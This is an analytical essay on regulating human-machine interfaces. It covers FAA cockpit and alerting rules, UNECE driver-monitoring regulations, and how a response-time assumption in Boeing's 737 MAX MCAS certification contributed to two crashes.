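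Without agreement on the criterion for success before the test, the result would be open to argument. According to the circular, errors in a test may mean that the design, procedures or training need to change, that the scenario was unrealistically difficult, or that the participants had too little training beforehand. A company that wants to keep its design has a reason to prefer the last two explanations.

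Making the mode label flash would still leave the crew only a few seconds to respond. Bainbridge advised relying on an automatic response for failures this fast. So the company changes the logic to make the autothrottle hold the selected speed whenever the aircraft stops descending, whatever the autopilot is doing. It then repeats the test and checks that the unexpected return of thrust does not confuse pilots who wanted the engines to stay at idle. If the crews keep the speed above 130 knots and understand what the aircraft is doing, the FAA can find that this part of the design complies.

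### Where the process goes wrong

Neither section 25.1302 nor the circular has a number like the 130 knots in the example, so someone has to propose one for each project. The FAA says in the circular that no validated method can reliably predict the probability of pilot errors, and that it is not feasible to set criteria for how often errors may occur in an evaluation.

This is partly because the samples are small. Even if all eight crews had reacted in time, the true failure rate could be as high as 31 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, because eight successes in a row would happen about 5 percent of the time at that rate. To rule out a failure rate above 1 percent, the company would need to test about 300 crews without a failure. Simulator tests are therefore much better at revealing that a design confuses people than at showing that it rarely does.

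Cessna predicted that "highly subjective criteria" would lead to disagreements between regulators and even between offices of the same agency. The FAA replied that the lack of criteria caused such differences, and that experience would refine the methods. Both could be right, because the rule gives officials a common list of questions but they can still disagree about the answers. Following the circular doesn't guarantee approval, since the FAA reserves the right to demand more evidence or a different design.

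Another weakness is the choice of test subjects. The circular tells applicants to consider who will take part and how much training they need first, but leaves both decisions to each project. A company test pilot who has worked on the new mode for months and suspects a failure is coming will probably react faster than an airline pilot near the end of a long day. Cessna pointed out that pilots perceive the same equipment differently depending on what they have flown, and the FAA replied that the rule was not intended to address those differences directly.

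The rule assumes training that may not exist yet. According to Cessna, manufacturers nearly always seek approval of an aircraft before its training programme is approved, so they would have to guess how a new design affects training. The FAA asks them to document new features and any assumptions that could affect training or procedures. This helps only if the people who later design the training act on those assumptions.

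The rule prohibits examining systems only one at a time, which is how teams of engineers build them and how similarity statements describe them. The circular says that the flight deck "should be evaluated as a whole". In the example, the autothrottle and the autopilot each did what their designers intended, and the danger came from the combination. Checking combinations quickly becomes more work as systems are added. Twenty systems make 190 possible pairs, not counting groups of three or more. The circular also notes that tests of only part of a flight deck may become less useful as evidence when systems are more integrated.

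Finally, the regulator needs staff who can judge whether a cockpit complies. Cessna complained that applicants might have to wait for the FAA's "limited" human factors specialists, and that there was no clear way to delegate the specialists' work. Cessna had a commercial interest in faster approvals, but the FAA largely agreed about delegation. It was still defining the roles of its own specialists, and said it would restrict the authority of designated employees until they gained experience.

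The specialists' reference material was also scattered across many documents. The Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, found that human factors guidance might take up a few pages in a document of several hundred, and that reviewing so many sources could add significantly to FAA staff's workload. It compiled the material on displays and controls into a single reference for them.

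The FAA remained concerned with cockpit automation after the rule took effect. Two months later, in September 2013, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) sent the agency 29 findings and 18 recommendations about the systems that manage an aircraft's flight path.

### Moving the detail into industry standards

For small aircraft, the FAA tried to solve part of the problem by moving technical detail out of the law. A rewritten Part 23, which covers aircraft with up to 19 passenger seats, took effect in 2017. It states general rules, and manufacturers can use industry standards to show that they comply. Most of these standards come from a committee of ASTM International, a private standards organisation.

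The FAA decides which standards to accept and sometimes changes them. *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2018) announced 63 means of compliance based on 30 ASTM standards. The FAA accepted 46 as published and the other 17 with its own changes. New Zealand's building code had nothing comparable for weathertightness.

The current specification, F3264-25, assigns detailed standards to each part of the law. AVweb reported that the FAA accepted it on 18 November 2026 as a means of compliance for 65 sections of Part 23. Manufacturers may use alternatives if the FAA accepts them. The agency had accepted earlier editions in 2020, 2022, 2024 and 2025, so the technical detail can change every year or two while the general rules stay largely the same. The ASTM committee does much of the drafting, which reduces the burden of revision, a drawback of specific requirements in the previous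 section's example.

The FAA's *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026) lists ten standards for section 23.2600, the general rule on the flight crew interface, including standards on flight controls, engine instruments and emergency parachutes. The FAA accepted the main standard on crew interfaces without changes. For another standard, on aircraft systems, it rejected ASTM's tables of which requirements apply to which aircraft and left that decision to its own staff.

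Some of the detailed requirements are specific enough to measure. When a small aircraft enters or recovers from a stall below 25,000 feet, normal use of the controls must be able to prevent more than 20 degrees of roll or change of heading. Even these detailed requirements leave room for judgement. An aircraft that stalls during a turn is not supposed to roll past level to the other side, but under the FAA's notes, one that does can pass if the test pilot judges that there is enough roll control to prevent a large overshoot.

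The arrangement has drawbacks. The law is free to read, but ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Normal Category Aeroplanes Certification* (2025), which contains F3264-25, sells for $80. Companies also have an interest in what the standards require of them, so the FAA needs people who can tell when a standard is too weak.

The standards are also least helpful for new kinds of automation. ASTM includes only automation that its committee considers mature enough for general use, and the FAA states that its accepted methods are for traditional aircraft, "not for novel designs". A manufacturer with a new way of sharing control between pilot and computer therefore has to work out with the FAA how far the standards apply and what other evidence it needs.

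## Writing a specific interface requirement

Section 25.1302 leaves most cockpit design decisions to the designer, but US law is much more specific about flight crew alerts, which are the displays, sounds and vibrations that notify pilots of a fault and show how urgent it is. Section 25.1322 of the Code of Federal Regulations specifies the colours of these alerts and how many senses they must engage. The FAA has had to replace the original text, and its published replies to manufacturers show where specific wording causes problems.

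### From coloured lights to alerts

The original text took effect in February 1977 and covered only lights. Red meant a hazard, such as an engine fire, that might need immediate action. Amber meant that the crew might have to act later, and green meant that a system was operating safely. Any other colour, including white, could mark something less urgent, such as a change in a system's status. Each light normally covered a single reading, such as high engine oil temperature.

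By 2009, electronic displays had largely replaced these separate lights. Computers could rank several alerts, hold back those that did not matter in a given phase of flight, and show a message such as "CONFIG DOORS" with a checklist. *Flightcrew Alerting* (2009), the FAA's proposal for a new text, lists the gaps in the old one: no order of priority, no definition of an advisory (although the word was in the old title), and nothing about sound, vibration or nuisance alerts. The old text also allowed amber for cautions but not yellow, which looks much the same.

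Better systems still reached cockpits under the outdated text, but approving them took more work. When a manufacturer wanted to install an advanced display, the FAA had to write special conditions and papers on how to treat it. This continued until January 2011, when the new text replaced the old one after 34 years.

The FAA justified the change with a break-even calculation. Manufacturers estimated an average cost of $0.7 million for each new design, and the FAA expected 0.55 new designs a year. The total cost over 20 years would be 0.7 × 0.55 × 20 = $7.7 million. At $830,000 per serious injury, the rule would pay for itself by preventing ten such injuries. The FAA thought this extremely likely, given how often confusion over alerts had contributed to accidents.

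Its main example was an August 1987 crash that killed 154 people just after takeoff from Detroit. The takeoff warning had not alerted the pilots that the aircraft was not properly set up. This is an odd example, because better colours and alerts through a second sense do not help if the alert never comes on. When Embraer, a Brazilian manufacturer, asked how pilots would learn that the alerting system itself had failed, the FAA left that to the manufacturers.

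### What the current text requires

The current text, in the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), has three levels of alert. The examples in the table come from the 2009 proposal.

| Level | What pilots must do | Colour | Senses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice at once and respond at once | Red | At least two | Rudder trim is off centre at takeoff thrust |
| Caution | Notice at once, respond afterwards | Amber or yellow | At least two | Autothrottle disconnects |
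| Advisory | Notice, and perhaps respond afterwards | Any except red or green | No minimum | One fuel pump fails in a tank that has others |

The manufacturer chooses which two senses to use from sight, hearing and touch. Cessna argued that some cautions did not justify a second cue. The FAA kept the requirement because pilots must notice both warnings and cautions immediately and may miss a light while looking out of the window. Guidance compiled by the US Department of Transportation (2013) goes further and calls for one unique tone for master warnings and another for master cautions.

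Much of the section deals with alerts that pilots should not get. A false alert comes from a fault in the alerting system. A nuisance alert occurs when the system works as designed but the alert is unnecessary, such as a landing gear warning in a phase of flight when no pilot would have the gear down. Both kinds add to pilots' workload and make them slower to believe a real alert.

Pilots must be able to acknowledge and silence an ordinary warning or caution, usually by pressing the light, unless the alert has to be continuous. Silencing an alert that has gone off because of a fault must be harder, because pilots could otherwise get used to cancelling every alert with the same movement. The control must not be one that a pilot could operate by accident or out of habit, and once the alert is silenced, the cockpit must clearly show that it is off.

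The section is therefore a mixture of specific and general wording:

| Requirement | How specific it is |
|---|---|
| Red for warnings, amber or yellow for cautions | An inspector can check it by looking |
| Cues through at least two senses | Fixes the number and leaves the choice of senses open |
| Remove the alert when the condition ends | A test gives a yes or no |
| Make alerts easy to detect and understand, even several at once | Needs evidence from pilots |
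| Minimize the effects of false and nuisance alerts | Needs judgement, and becomes stricter as technology improves |

The General Aviation Manufacturers Association was worried about the last row and told the FAA that "minimize" would be a continually moving target. The FAA agreed in *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), which contains the final rule and the agency's replies. As methods improve, it will expect manufacturers to use the best of them. That is uncomfortable for manufacturers, but it should also keep this part of the section useful for longer than the part on colours.

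### What manufacturers disputed

The hardest arguments were about the FAA's proposal to ban amber and yellow for advisories, which was meant to let pilots tell them from cautions at a glance. Boeing and Airbus replied that no known accident or incident had come from confusing the two, that few other colours are available in cockpits, and that pilots would not recognise an advisory in another colour as a sign of something abnormal.

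Colours are in short supply because FAA guidance recommends using no more than six in a cockpit. Boeing used red for warnings and amber for both cautions and advisories, which left four for everything else, while a manufacturer with a separate advisory colour had three. The FAA gave way on the ban but still recommends a separate colour where possible. The lack of known accidents is fairly weak evidence for Boeing's position, because an investigation may never establish that a pilot hesitated over a colour, but the FAA had no accident to cite in support of the ban either.

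Another problem was the head-up display, a piece of glass in front of the pilot that shows flight information over the view outside. Many of these displays have only one colour, so a strict colour rule would have kept alerts off them, although the FAA believed alerts there made flying safer. The final text allows them to distinguish alert levels by other means, such as shape, size or position, if those means work as well as colour would. This is close to the equivalency clauses other regulators use, but it applies only where the display can't show the required colours.

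Boeing wanted an exception for alerts that also appeared in colour on the panel below the head-up display. The FAA refused because it does not expect a pilot using the head-up display to scan the panel as well.

The vaguest part of the section requires that any use of red, amber and yellow for purposes other than alerting not "adversely affect" alerting. WSI, a weather information company, warned that every designer would interpret this differently. In reply, the FAA listed some adverse effects, such as slowing pilots' response to an alert, and said that finding them would usually take simulator or flight tests. Showing compliance therefore usually requires the same kind of evidence as section 25.1302.

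The revised section applies only to designs whose makers applied for approval after it took effect, and to some changes to older designs. This limit later mattered a great deal for the 737 MAX.

### Warning a driver who stops paying attention

Car regulators have gone further than the FAA by setting numerical limits on how long a person may stop paying attention. The main rules come from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle regulations apply in many countries outside the United States. A national authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, a process closer to aircraft approval than to the self-certification used for cars in the United States.

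UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible and has to keep watching. The regulation uses "shall" for what the system must always do, "shall aim to" for what it should normally do but circumstances may prevent, and "shall be designed to" for what an authority can judge better from the design than from a test. These distinctions are useful to anyone drafting a rule because manufacturers can see in advance what kind of evidence each requirement calls for.

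The driver must be able to override the steering with no more than 50 newtons of force, and the system must be off at the start of each drive. It may activate only if the driver is seated with the belt fastened. It must monitor both the driver's hands and eyes.

Suppose a driver travelling at 100 km/h with both hands on the wheel looks down at a phone and ignores every warning. The table gives the latest moment the car must act under the original 2024 text. A manufacturer may design the car to act sooner or skip a stage.

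| Seconds | What the car must do | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet; the driver has just looked away | 0 m |
| 5 | Ask for eyes on the road, normally with a visual signal plus sound or vibration | 139 m |
| 8 | Repeat the request more strongly | 222 m |
| 13 | Tell the driver to take over at once without assistance | 361 m |
| 18 | Begin bringing itself to a safe stop | 500 m |

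If the car then slows at a steady 3 metres per second squared (an assumed figure), it needs another 9 seconds and 129 metres to stop. By that point it has travelled about 630 metres since the driver looked away. If this happens more than once in a drive, the manufacturer must have a way to lock the system out until the next start.

Drivers are allowed more time with their hands off the wheel than with their eyes off the road. A driver who lets go of the wheel but visibly watches the road may get the first request after 10 seconds, a stronger one after 20 and the automatic stop after 30. Without proof that the driver is watching, each of these comes 5 seconds earlier. The first hands-on request can be purely visual, but the eyes-on request normally has to reach a second sense, because a driver looking elsewhere will probably not see a symbol.

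UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself for a time and the person need not watch the road. The version UN countries adopted in 2020 requires the system to ask the driver to take over when it can no longer continue, and to strengthen the request within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car stops itself, but normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the first request. Later amendments have mostly concerned what the car may do by itself. *UN R157*, on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, describes an amendment that limits ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle.

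Under Regulation 171, the car may wait at most 10 seconds after the first strengthened request before stopping, because the driver was supposed to be watching all along. Under Regulation 157, the car must wait at least 10 seconds before stopping, because the driver was allowed to look away and needs time to work out what is happening.

### Revisions, and China's own standard

Regulation 171 took effect in September 2024 and has changed quickly. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) summarizes a first set of amendments, which lets some systems omit the hands-on request and start manoeuvres by themselves. UN countries adopted a second set in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Norway welcomed the second set's improvements to driver monitoring but warned that more hands-off driving could bring these systems too close to automated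 driving.

A further proposal would let cars omit hands-on requests at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The UN working party on automated vehicles approved it in May 2026 and sent it to a vote scheduled for November. The definition of such a road in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) includes at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a physical barrier between directions, and no intersections or pedestrian crossings at road level.

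In January 2026, China was still developing its own mandatory standard for combined driver assistance, its term for similar systems, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). China's representative said the country was following the UN text closely and asked whether, before that text was changed again, anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. Norway's representative raised a similar question.

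The head of the UN drafting group replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in the last one. That explains why the amendments came so fast but does not answer the question. The working party's chair added that the group would welcome safety data from all delegations.

In May, China's expert also objected that the "highway-like" category was incompatible with China's road classification. Permissions that depend on road type are harder to transfer to another country than the timings in Regulation 171, which are in seconds and mean the same thing everywhere.

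### What the evidence supports

The best-supported assumption behind these rules is that looking away from the road is dangerous. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, cites a 2006 study that recorded people in everyday driving. In that study, looking away from the road for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash, compared with normal driving. A review for the European Commission found two recommended limits for a single glance, 1.6 and 2 seconds.

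Regulation 171 allows 5 seconds before the first warning, so a driver's glance can last well into the dangerous range without triggering one. At 100 km/h, a car covers 56 metres in 2 seconds and 139 metres in 5. One reason for the longer limit is that the 2006 result comes from normal driving, in which a car drifts if nobody steers, whereas an assisted car can hold its lane for a while. Another is that a 2-second limit would produce many more warnings, and the FAA associates nuisance alerts with a loss of trust. But assistance also gives drivers a reason to look away more often.

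The Dutch Safety Board reached a similar conclusion from a two-year investigation of crashes, published in 2019. It found that drivers overestimated, misunderstood and misused assisted driving systems and disengaged from driving. Regulation 171 warns that the better a system works, the less closely the driver is likely to supervise it.

None of this shows that a warning at 5 seconds changes what drivers do. They might learn to keep their eyes on the road, or just to look up every 4 seconds. To find out which, researchers would have to compare drivers with and without the warnings over weeks. They would have to count glances and late takeovers as well as answered warnings, because a driver who answers every warning within a second may still be relying on the car's prompts to look up. Until regulators have such results, the timings are best treated as reasonable engineering judgements.

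Regulators have still chosen to require driver monitoring, for ordinary driving as well as assisted driving. *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, by the British transport research company TRL, reports that the EU has required basic distraction monitoring in new types of vehicle since July 2024, with all new vehicles to follow in July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* records that UN countries adopted a regulation based on the EU's rules by 35 votes to none.

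### How specific requirements fail

The easiest way to monitor drivers is to measure the torque, or twisting force, that they apply to the steering wheel. A driver who is reading messages can pass this check by resting a hand on the rim, and hanging a weight on the wheel may also work. But an attentive driver who holds the wheel lightly may get a warning. This weakness featured in the dispute over Tesla's Autopilot recall.

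Cameras are better but can also make mistakes. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, distinguishes two ways of looking away in its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2024). In an "owl" movement the head turns first and the eyes follow, while in a "lizard" movement the eyes move and the face stays forward. A camera that tracks only the head can miss a lizard movement. Regulation 171 requires at least eye tracking but lets the system use head position when it can't determine where the eyes are looking. A driver whose eyes are hidden from the camera could then face forward and read a phone held low without being detected.

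The timings also leave a gap. To count as looking at the road again, a driver must do so for long enough to suit the situation, but the only fixed minimum is 0.2 seconds. If a manufacturer used that minimum, a driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely, never reaching the 5-second limit despite having eyes off the road 96 percent of the time (4.9 / 5.1). To address this, the drafters also required manufacturers to have strategies for repeated short glances. That requirement is general, so its effect depends on how strictly each authority judges those strategies.

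Alerts that work well separately can also interfere with each other. Under Regulation 171, looking at the instrument panel does not count as looking at the road. If a manufacturer puts the hands-on symbol on that panel, the driver has to look away from the road to read it, and continuing to look at it will trigger the eyes-on request. The car must also give a sound or vibration whenever the speed limit changes, although drivers may turn this off permanently. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to rank simultaneous messages by urgency, much as section 25.1322 does for pilots, but ranking doesn't solve the problem of having too many alerts.

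A rule can remain in force after the technology it was written for has become obsolete, as the 1977 requirement for lights did. Regulation 171 has the opposite problem. Its first version required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and the drafters began removing that requirement within months. Frequent revision keeps a rule current, but the regulator never finds out which version worked if it revises the rule again before anyone has measured the effect of the last change.

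Specific timings for a driver's attention serve no purpose when there is no driver. In June 2026, UN countries adopted a regulation on fully driverless systems that relies mainly on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

### Four tests for a draft

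These failures suggest four tests that a specific requirement should pass before it becomes law. To apply them to an example, suppose a regulator begins with the sentence "The car must make sure that the driver is paying attention."

An interface requirement should specify something a laboratory can measure. Nobody can measure attention directly. According to Regulation 171, monitoring systems detect physical signs and cannot assess whether the driver is mentally engaged in driving. A regulator could instead require the car to sound a warning, above 10 km/h, once the driver's eyes have been off the road for 3 seconds (the numbers are invented), because a laboratory can time that. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) already records when a test driver's gaze reaches a given spot, when it returns to the road and when the required warning should come.

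The requirement should be hard to defeat. A driver could evade a 3-second limit on single glances by looking away for 2.9 seconds, glancing up for 0.2 and looking away again. So the regulator also limits the total time spent looking away to 10 seconds in any 30. Three of these cycles take 9.3 seconds, including 8.7 spent looking away, so the warning comes 1.3 seconds into the fourth, 10.6 seconds after the driver first looked away. A driver who looks at the radio for 1 second in every 5 looks away for only 6 seconds in 30 and gets no warning. The test should include drivers who move only their eyes and drivers in sunglasses, and someone should be paid to try to fool the system.

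**Does it serve a control task?** Watching the road helps a driver notice a fault, but it helps less if the driver doesn't know that the car has stopped steering. The regulator may therefore need a separate requirement to show when assistance ends. A stop button, which the EU AI Act mentions as one way to interrupt an AI system, helps a person act in time but doesn't support the other abilities needed for control. If nobody can say which of these abilities a required feature supports, it was probably required because it already existed.

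UN drafters have proposed adding a statement to Regulation 171 that it is based on current technology and is under continuous review based on data, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The intention is good, but the statement sets no deadline for a review. A June 2026 proposal for the second set of amendments, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), included a date of 1 September 2029 for refusing certain type approvals. Such a date makes manufacturers move to a newer text but doesn't require the regulator to check whether that text works.

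A review clause should specify both the deadline for the review and the data it will use. In the example, manufacturers could report crashes, along with the number of first warnings, repeated warnings and automatic stops per thousand hours of assisted driving, and the regulator would have to publish a decision within three years. The requirement should stay in force until the regulator publishes its decision, even if it misses the deadline, because opponents of a safety rule have a reason to delay the review if the rule expires by default.

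## Testing whether people will respond in time

Anyone can read and question the time limits in Regulation 171, but assumptions about how fast pilots respond are harder to find because they are usually in a manufacturer's safety analysis. In its analysis for the 737 MAX airliner, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a certain fault within about four seconds. Two crews who faced that fault, in 2018 and 2019, lost control of their aircraft, and 346 people died.

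### How a safety analysis counts on people

Section 25.1309 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires airliner manufacturers to work out what happens when equipment fails. Failures with worse effects must be rarer, so engineers assign each failure to a hazard class that limits how often it may occur. The limits in the table come from the FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024), a proposed rule that also explains the existing rules.

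| Hazard class | Typical effect | How often it may happen |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | No limit |
| Major | Less control, less backup or noticeably more work | Up to 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | A crew so overloaded that nobody can rely on it | Up to 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | Up to 1 in 1 billion |

Assuming that pilots will correct a failure can move it to a milder class in this table. Suppose a computer can push an aircraft's nose down by mistake. If nobody corrects it, the aircraft crashes, so the failure is catastrophic. If the analysis assumes that the pilots will notice and correct it, the only effect is extra work for them, and the failure is major. The manufacturer may then let it happen 10,000 times as often, so one sensor may be enough where several would otherwise be needed.

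FAA guidance permits such assumptions. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), issued after the two crashes, notes that this permission depends partly on the manufacturer showing that its controls and warnings minimize crew errors.

The trouble is that the analysis leaves out the crews who fail. Take a fault that happens once in 100,000 flight hours, the limit for the major class, and suppose that 1 crew in 100 does not recover (an invented figure):

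1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

The fault then causes one crash in every 10 million hours, a hundred times the catastrophic limit. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have a crash about every three years. At the catastrophic limit, it would have one about every 330 years.

The manufacturer could meet the limit again by making the fault a hundred times rarer. The alternative is to show that no more than 1 crew in 10,000 fails to recover. No simulator test can show that, because about 30,000 crews would have to be tested without a failure, compared with 300 to rule out a failure rate of 1 percent. A hazard class that depends on the pilots therefore rests on judgement, however precise the rest of the analysis is.

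### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in March 2017, is the fourth generation of an aircraft that dates from 1967. Its engines are larger than the previous generation's. Boeing found that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high. If this angle gets too large, the aircraft stalls. To make the aircraft handle as FAA standards require, Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

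MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It did this when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold. Pilots normally adjust, or trim, the stabiliser's angle with switches on the control wheel, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. They could use these switches to stop or reverse what MCAS did, but if the measured angle of attack was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

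The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a false reading from one was enough to set off MCAS because the software did not compare them.

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. In March 2016 it decided to extend the function to low speeds, to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall. According to the FAA, the furthest MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation rose from 0.55 to 2.5 degrees. This made it far more important how quickly pilots responded. The stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would take about 2 seconds to move 0.55 degrees (if the earlier version moved at the same rate) and about 9 seconds to move 2.5. A pilot who reacted after 8 seconds instead of 2 would have had no more movement to correct under the smaller limit, but four times as much under the larger one.

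Boeing did not update its written safety analysis to reflect the change. The main source is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA convened the review panel, with members from NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The panel found that Boeing had last updated its system safety assessment for a version of the software with only high-speed values, and it found no documented safety analysis of the two later versions. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case. The NTSB reported that Boeing did have pilots reassess the hazard in a simulator after the 2016 change, and that it continued to classify MCAS failures in normal flight as major.

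Boeing rated one MCAS failure as hazardous when it occurred in a part of the flight envelope (the range of speeds and manoeuvres) that aircraft rarely enter. To meet the limit of 1 in 10 million hours for hazardous failures, it multiplied the probability of the failure by 1 in 1,000, the assumed chance of being in that part of the envelope, so a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 hours was low enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this was not standard practice, and that the 1 in 1,000 came from guidance meant for choosing flight tests.

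### Where the four seconds came from

In some flight tests, a test pilot introduces a fault and then waits before correcting it. In its guidance, the FAA often assumes that a pilot needs one second to recognize the fault and three more to react. Without the wait, the aircraft would seem easier to save than it is, because the test pilot knows the fault is coming.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to treat these figures as a prediction that airline pilots will respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS would move the stabiliser 1.08 degrees in that time (4 seconds × 0.27 degrees per second), and Boeing did not expect this to cause the pilots any difficulty.

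The panel could not find a study that supported the figures. The three-second figure dates back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Manufacturers have to justify a recognition time only if it is shorter than one second, so they can use one second without justifying it. In several FAA studies, private and other general aviation pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognize a malfunction and respond. A NASA study of working airline pilots also found much longer times than the guidance assumes, even when the pilots expected the event.

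For all its models, Boeing also assumed that pilots would easily recognize an unwanted movement and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. It assumed they would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column and follow the procedures they had memorized. Because it expected crews to restore the trim each time, Boeing concluded that several false activations of MCAS were no worse than one.

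The simulator tests had a similar gap. Boeing moved the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would, all the way to its limit, but did not feed the system a false angle-of-attack reading. A false reading would also have set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. The pilots in the simulator therefore had one problem with fairly clear signs, whereas an airline crew with a broken sensor would have several at once, and most of the alerts would point to something other than the stabiliser.

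Boeing's analysis of combined failures missed this for a different reason. It covered only the worst case, in which one angle-of-attack sensor fails completely and the other gives false readings. Boeing had already rated that case catastrophic, so adding MCAS could not make the rating worse, and the company did not update the analysis. Boeing never separately examined the simpler case of one sensor giving false readings, which occurred on both accident flights.

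### What the crews faced

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and the captain's airspeed and altitude readings were lower than the first officer's. After the crew raised the flaps, MCAS moved the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and five seconds later MCAS activated again.

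The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off, and raised them again. Over the next six minutes MCAS activated more than 20 times. The crew countered it each time, but only partly the last few times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several activations, they noticed the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down, and the captain turned off the electric trim with two cutout switches. The captain turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew trimmed with a hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

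On 7 November, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the symptoms of a false reading and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, and its left sensor soon read 59 degrees higher than the right. MCAS moved the stabiliser for 9 seconds at 0.27 degrees per second. This moved it about 2.4 degrees, more than twice as far as it would have moved in the four seconds Boeing allowed for. The captain started to trim back about 12 seconds after the movement began and corrected only part of it.

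After MCAS activated a second time, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. That stopped MCAS but left the nose trimmed down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. The FAA notes that the false reading had also disabled the automatic thrust control, and the engines stayed at takeoff power. The aircraft kept gaining speed, which makes the hand wheel harder to turn. The electric trim seems to have been on again about half a minute before the crash, since the flight recorder shows two short inputs from the pilots. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

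One of the three crews landed safely. Three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would fail, but Boeing had assumed that crews would recognize the problem and deal with it at the first activation, and none of the three did. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, spoke of a gap between the assumptions and what real crews experienced. The NTSB also stressed that its report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions. Whether the pilots could have flown better is a separate question from whether the design should have depended on their doing so.

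### Section 25.1302 and the regulator

Section 25.1302, the general rule on cockpit equipment, was part of the MAX's certification basis. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found it listed without exceptions in the aircraft's official data sheet, which indicates that it covered the whole aircraft, but Boeing and the FAA applied it only in part. Boeing did not identify MCAS as a system that had to comply, so nobody assessed MCAS against the rule or designed a human factors test for it.

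Novel features need stronger evidence under the FAA's circular, but Boeing's engineers did not think MCAS was novel, partly because a military tanker based on the 767 already had a version of it. The panel disagreed, because MCAS on the 737 worked quite differently. It also used the stabiliser to change how heavy the column felt, which regulators had not foreseen when they wrote the rules.

The FAA was badly placed to correct Boeing. Its office for overseeing the company had 45 people, including 24 engineers, to cover five families of aircraft. The Boeing organisation to which it delegated certification work had about 1,500 people. The FAA initially let this organisation accept about 40 percent of the project's certification plans, and later added more. It first kept the safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated those too. The panel believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS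 would probably have made the design safer.

Boeing's delegated employees also had trouble acting independently. The panel found signs of undue pressure on them, and the FAA's interviews had already led to a formal finding about it. Under Boeing's procedures, they were to try to resolve any difficulty inside the company before involving the FAA's experts. The panel did not connect this pressure to any particular decision about MCAS. It also did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use, and thought the extent of delegation would not have compromised safety on its own if the FAA had been adequately engaged.

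### Weak rule, unused rule or withheld information

Weak rules are one explanation for the failure. The guidance on response times was too weak, since it had no known evidence behind it and gave no clear direction on how to treat several alerts at once. It is less clear that section 25.1302 was too weak. A manufacturer could argue that the section did not cover MCAS, either because pilots did not "use" a system with no switch or display of its own, or because MCAS fell under the FAA's exclusion for automatic systems. The panel evidently thought the section did cover MCAS, but it also asked the FAA to review the section's scope.

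Another explanation is that Boeing withheld information. According to the FAA, the investigations generally found that Boeing had not adequately disclosed how much further MCAS could move the stabiliser, or that it now worked at low speeds. Around the time of that change, someone removed the description of MCAS from the draft manual for crews, and the FAA board that assesses pilot training was not fully aware of it. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, by the committee's majority staff, has a section titled "A Plan to Downplay MCAS". The Joint Authorities Technical Review described a less deliberate failure, in which some FAA staff knew about MCAS, but the details were scattered across many documents and reached groups that did not talk to each other. The hazard analysis arrived too late for the FAA to influence the design.

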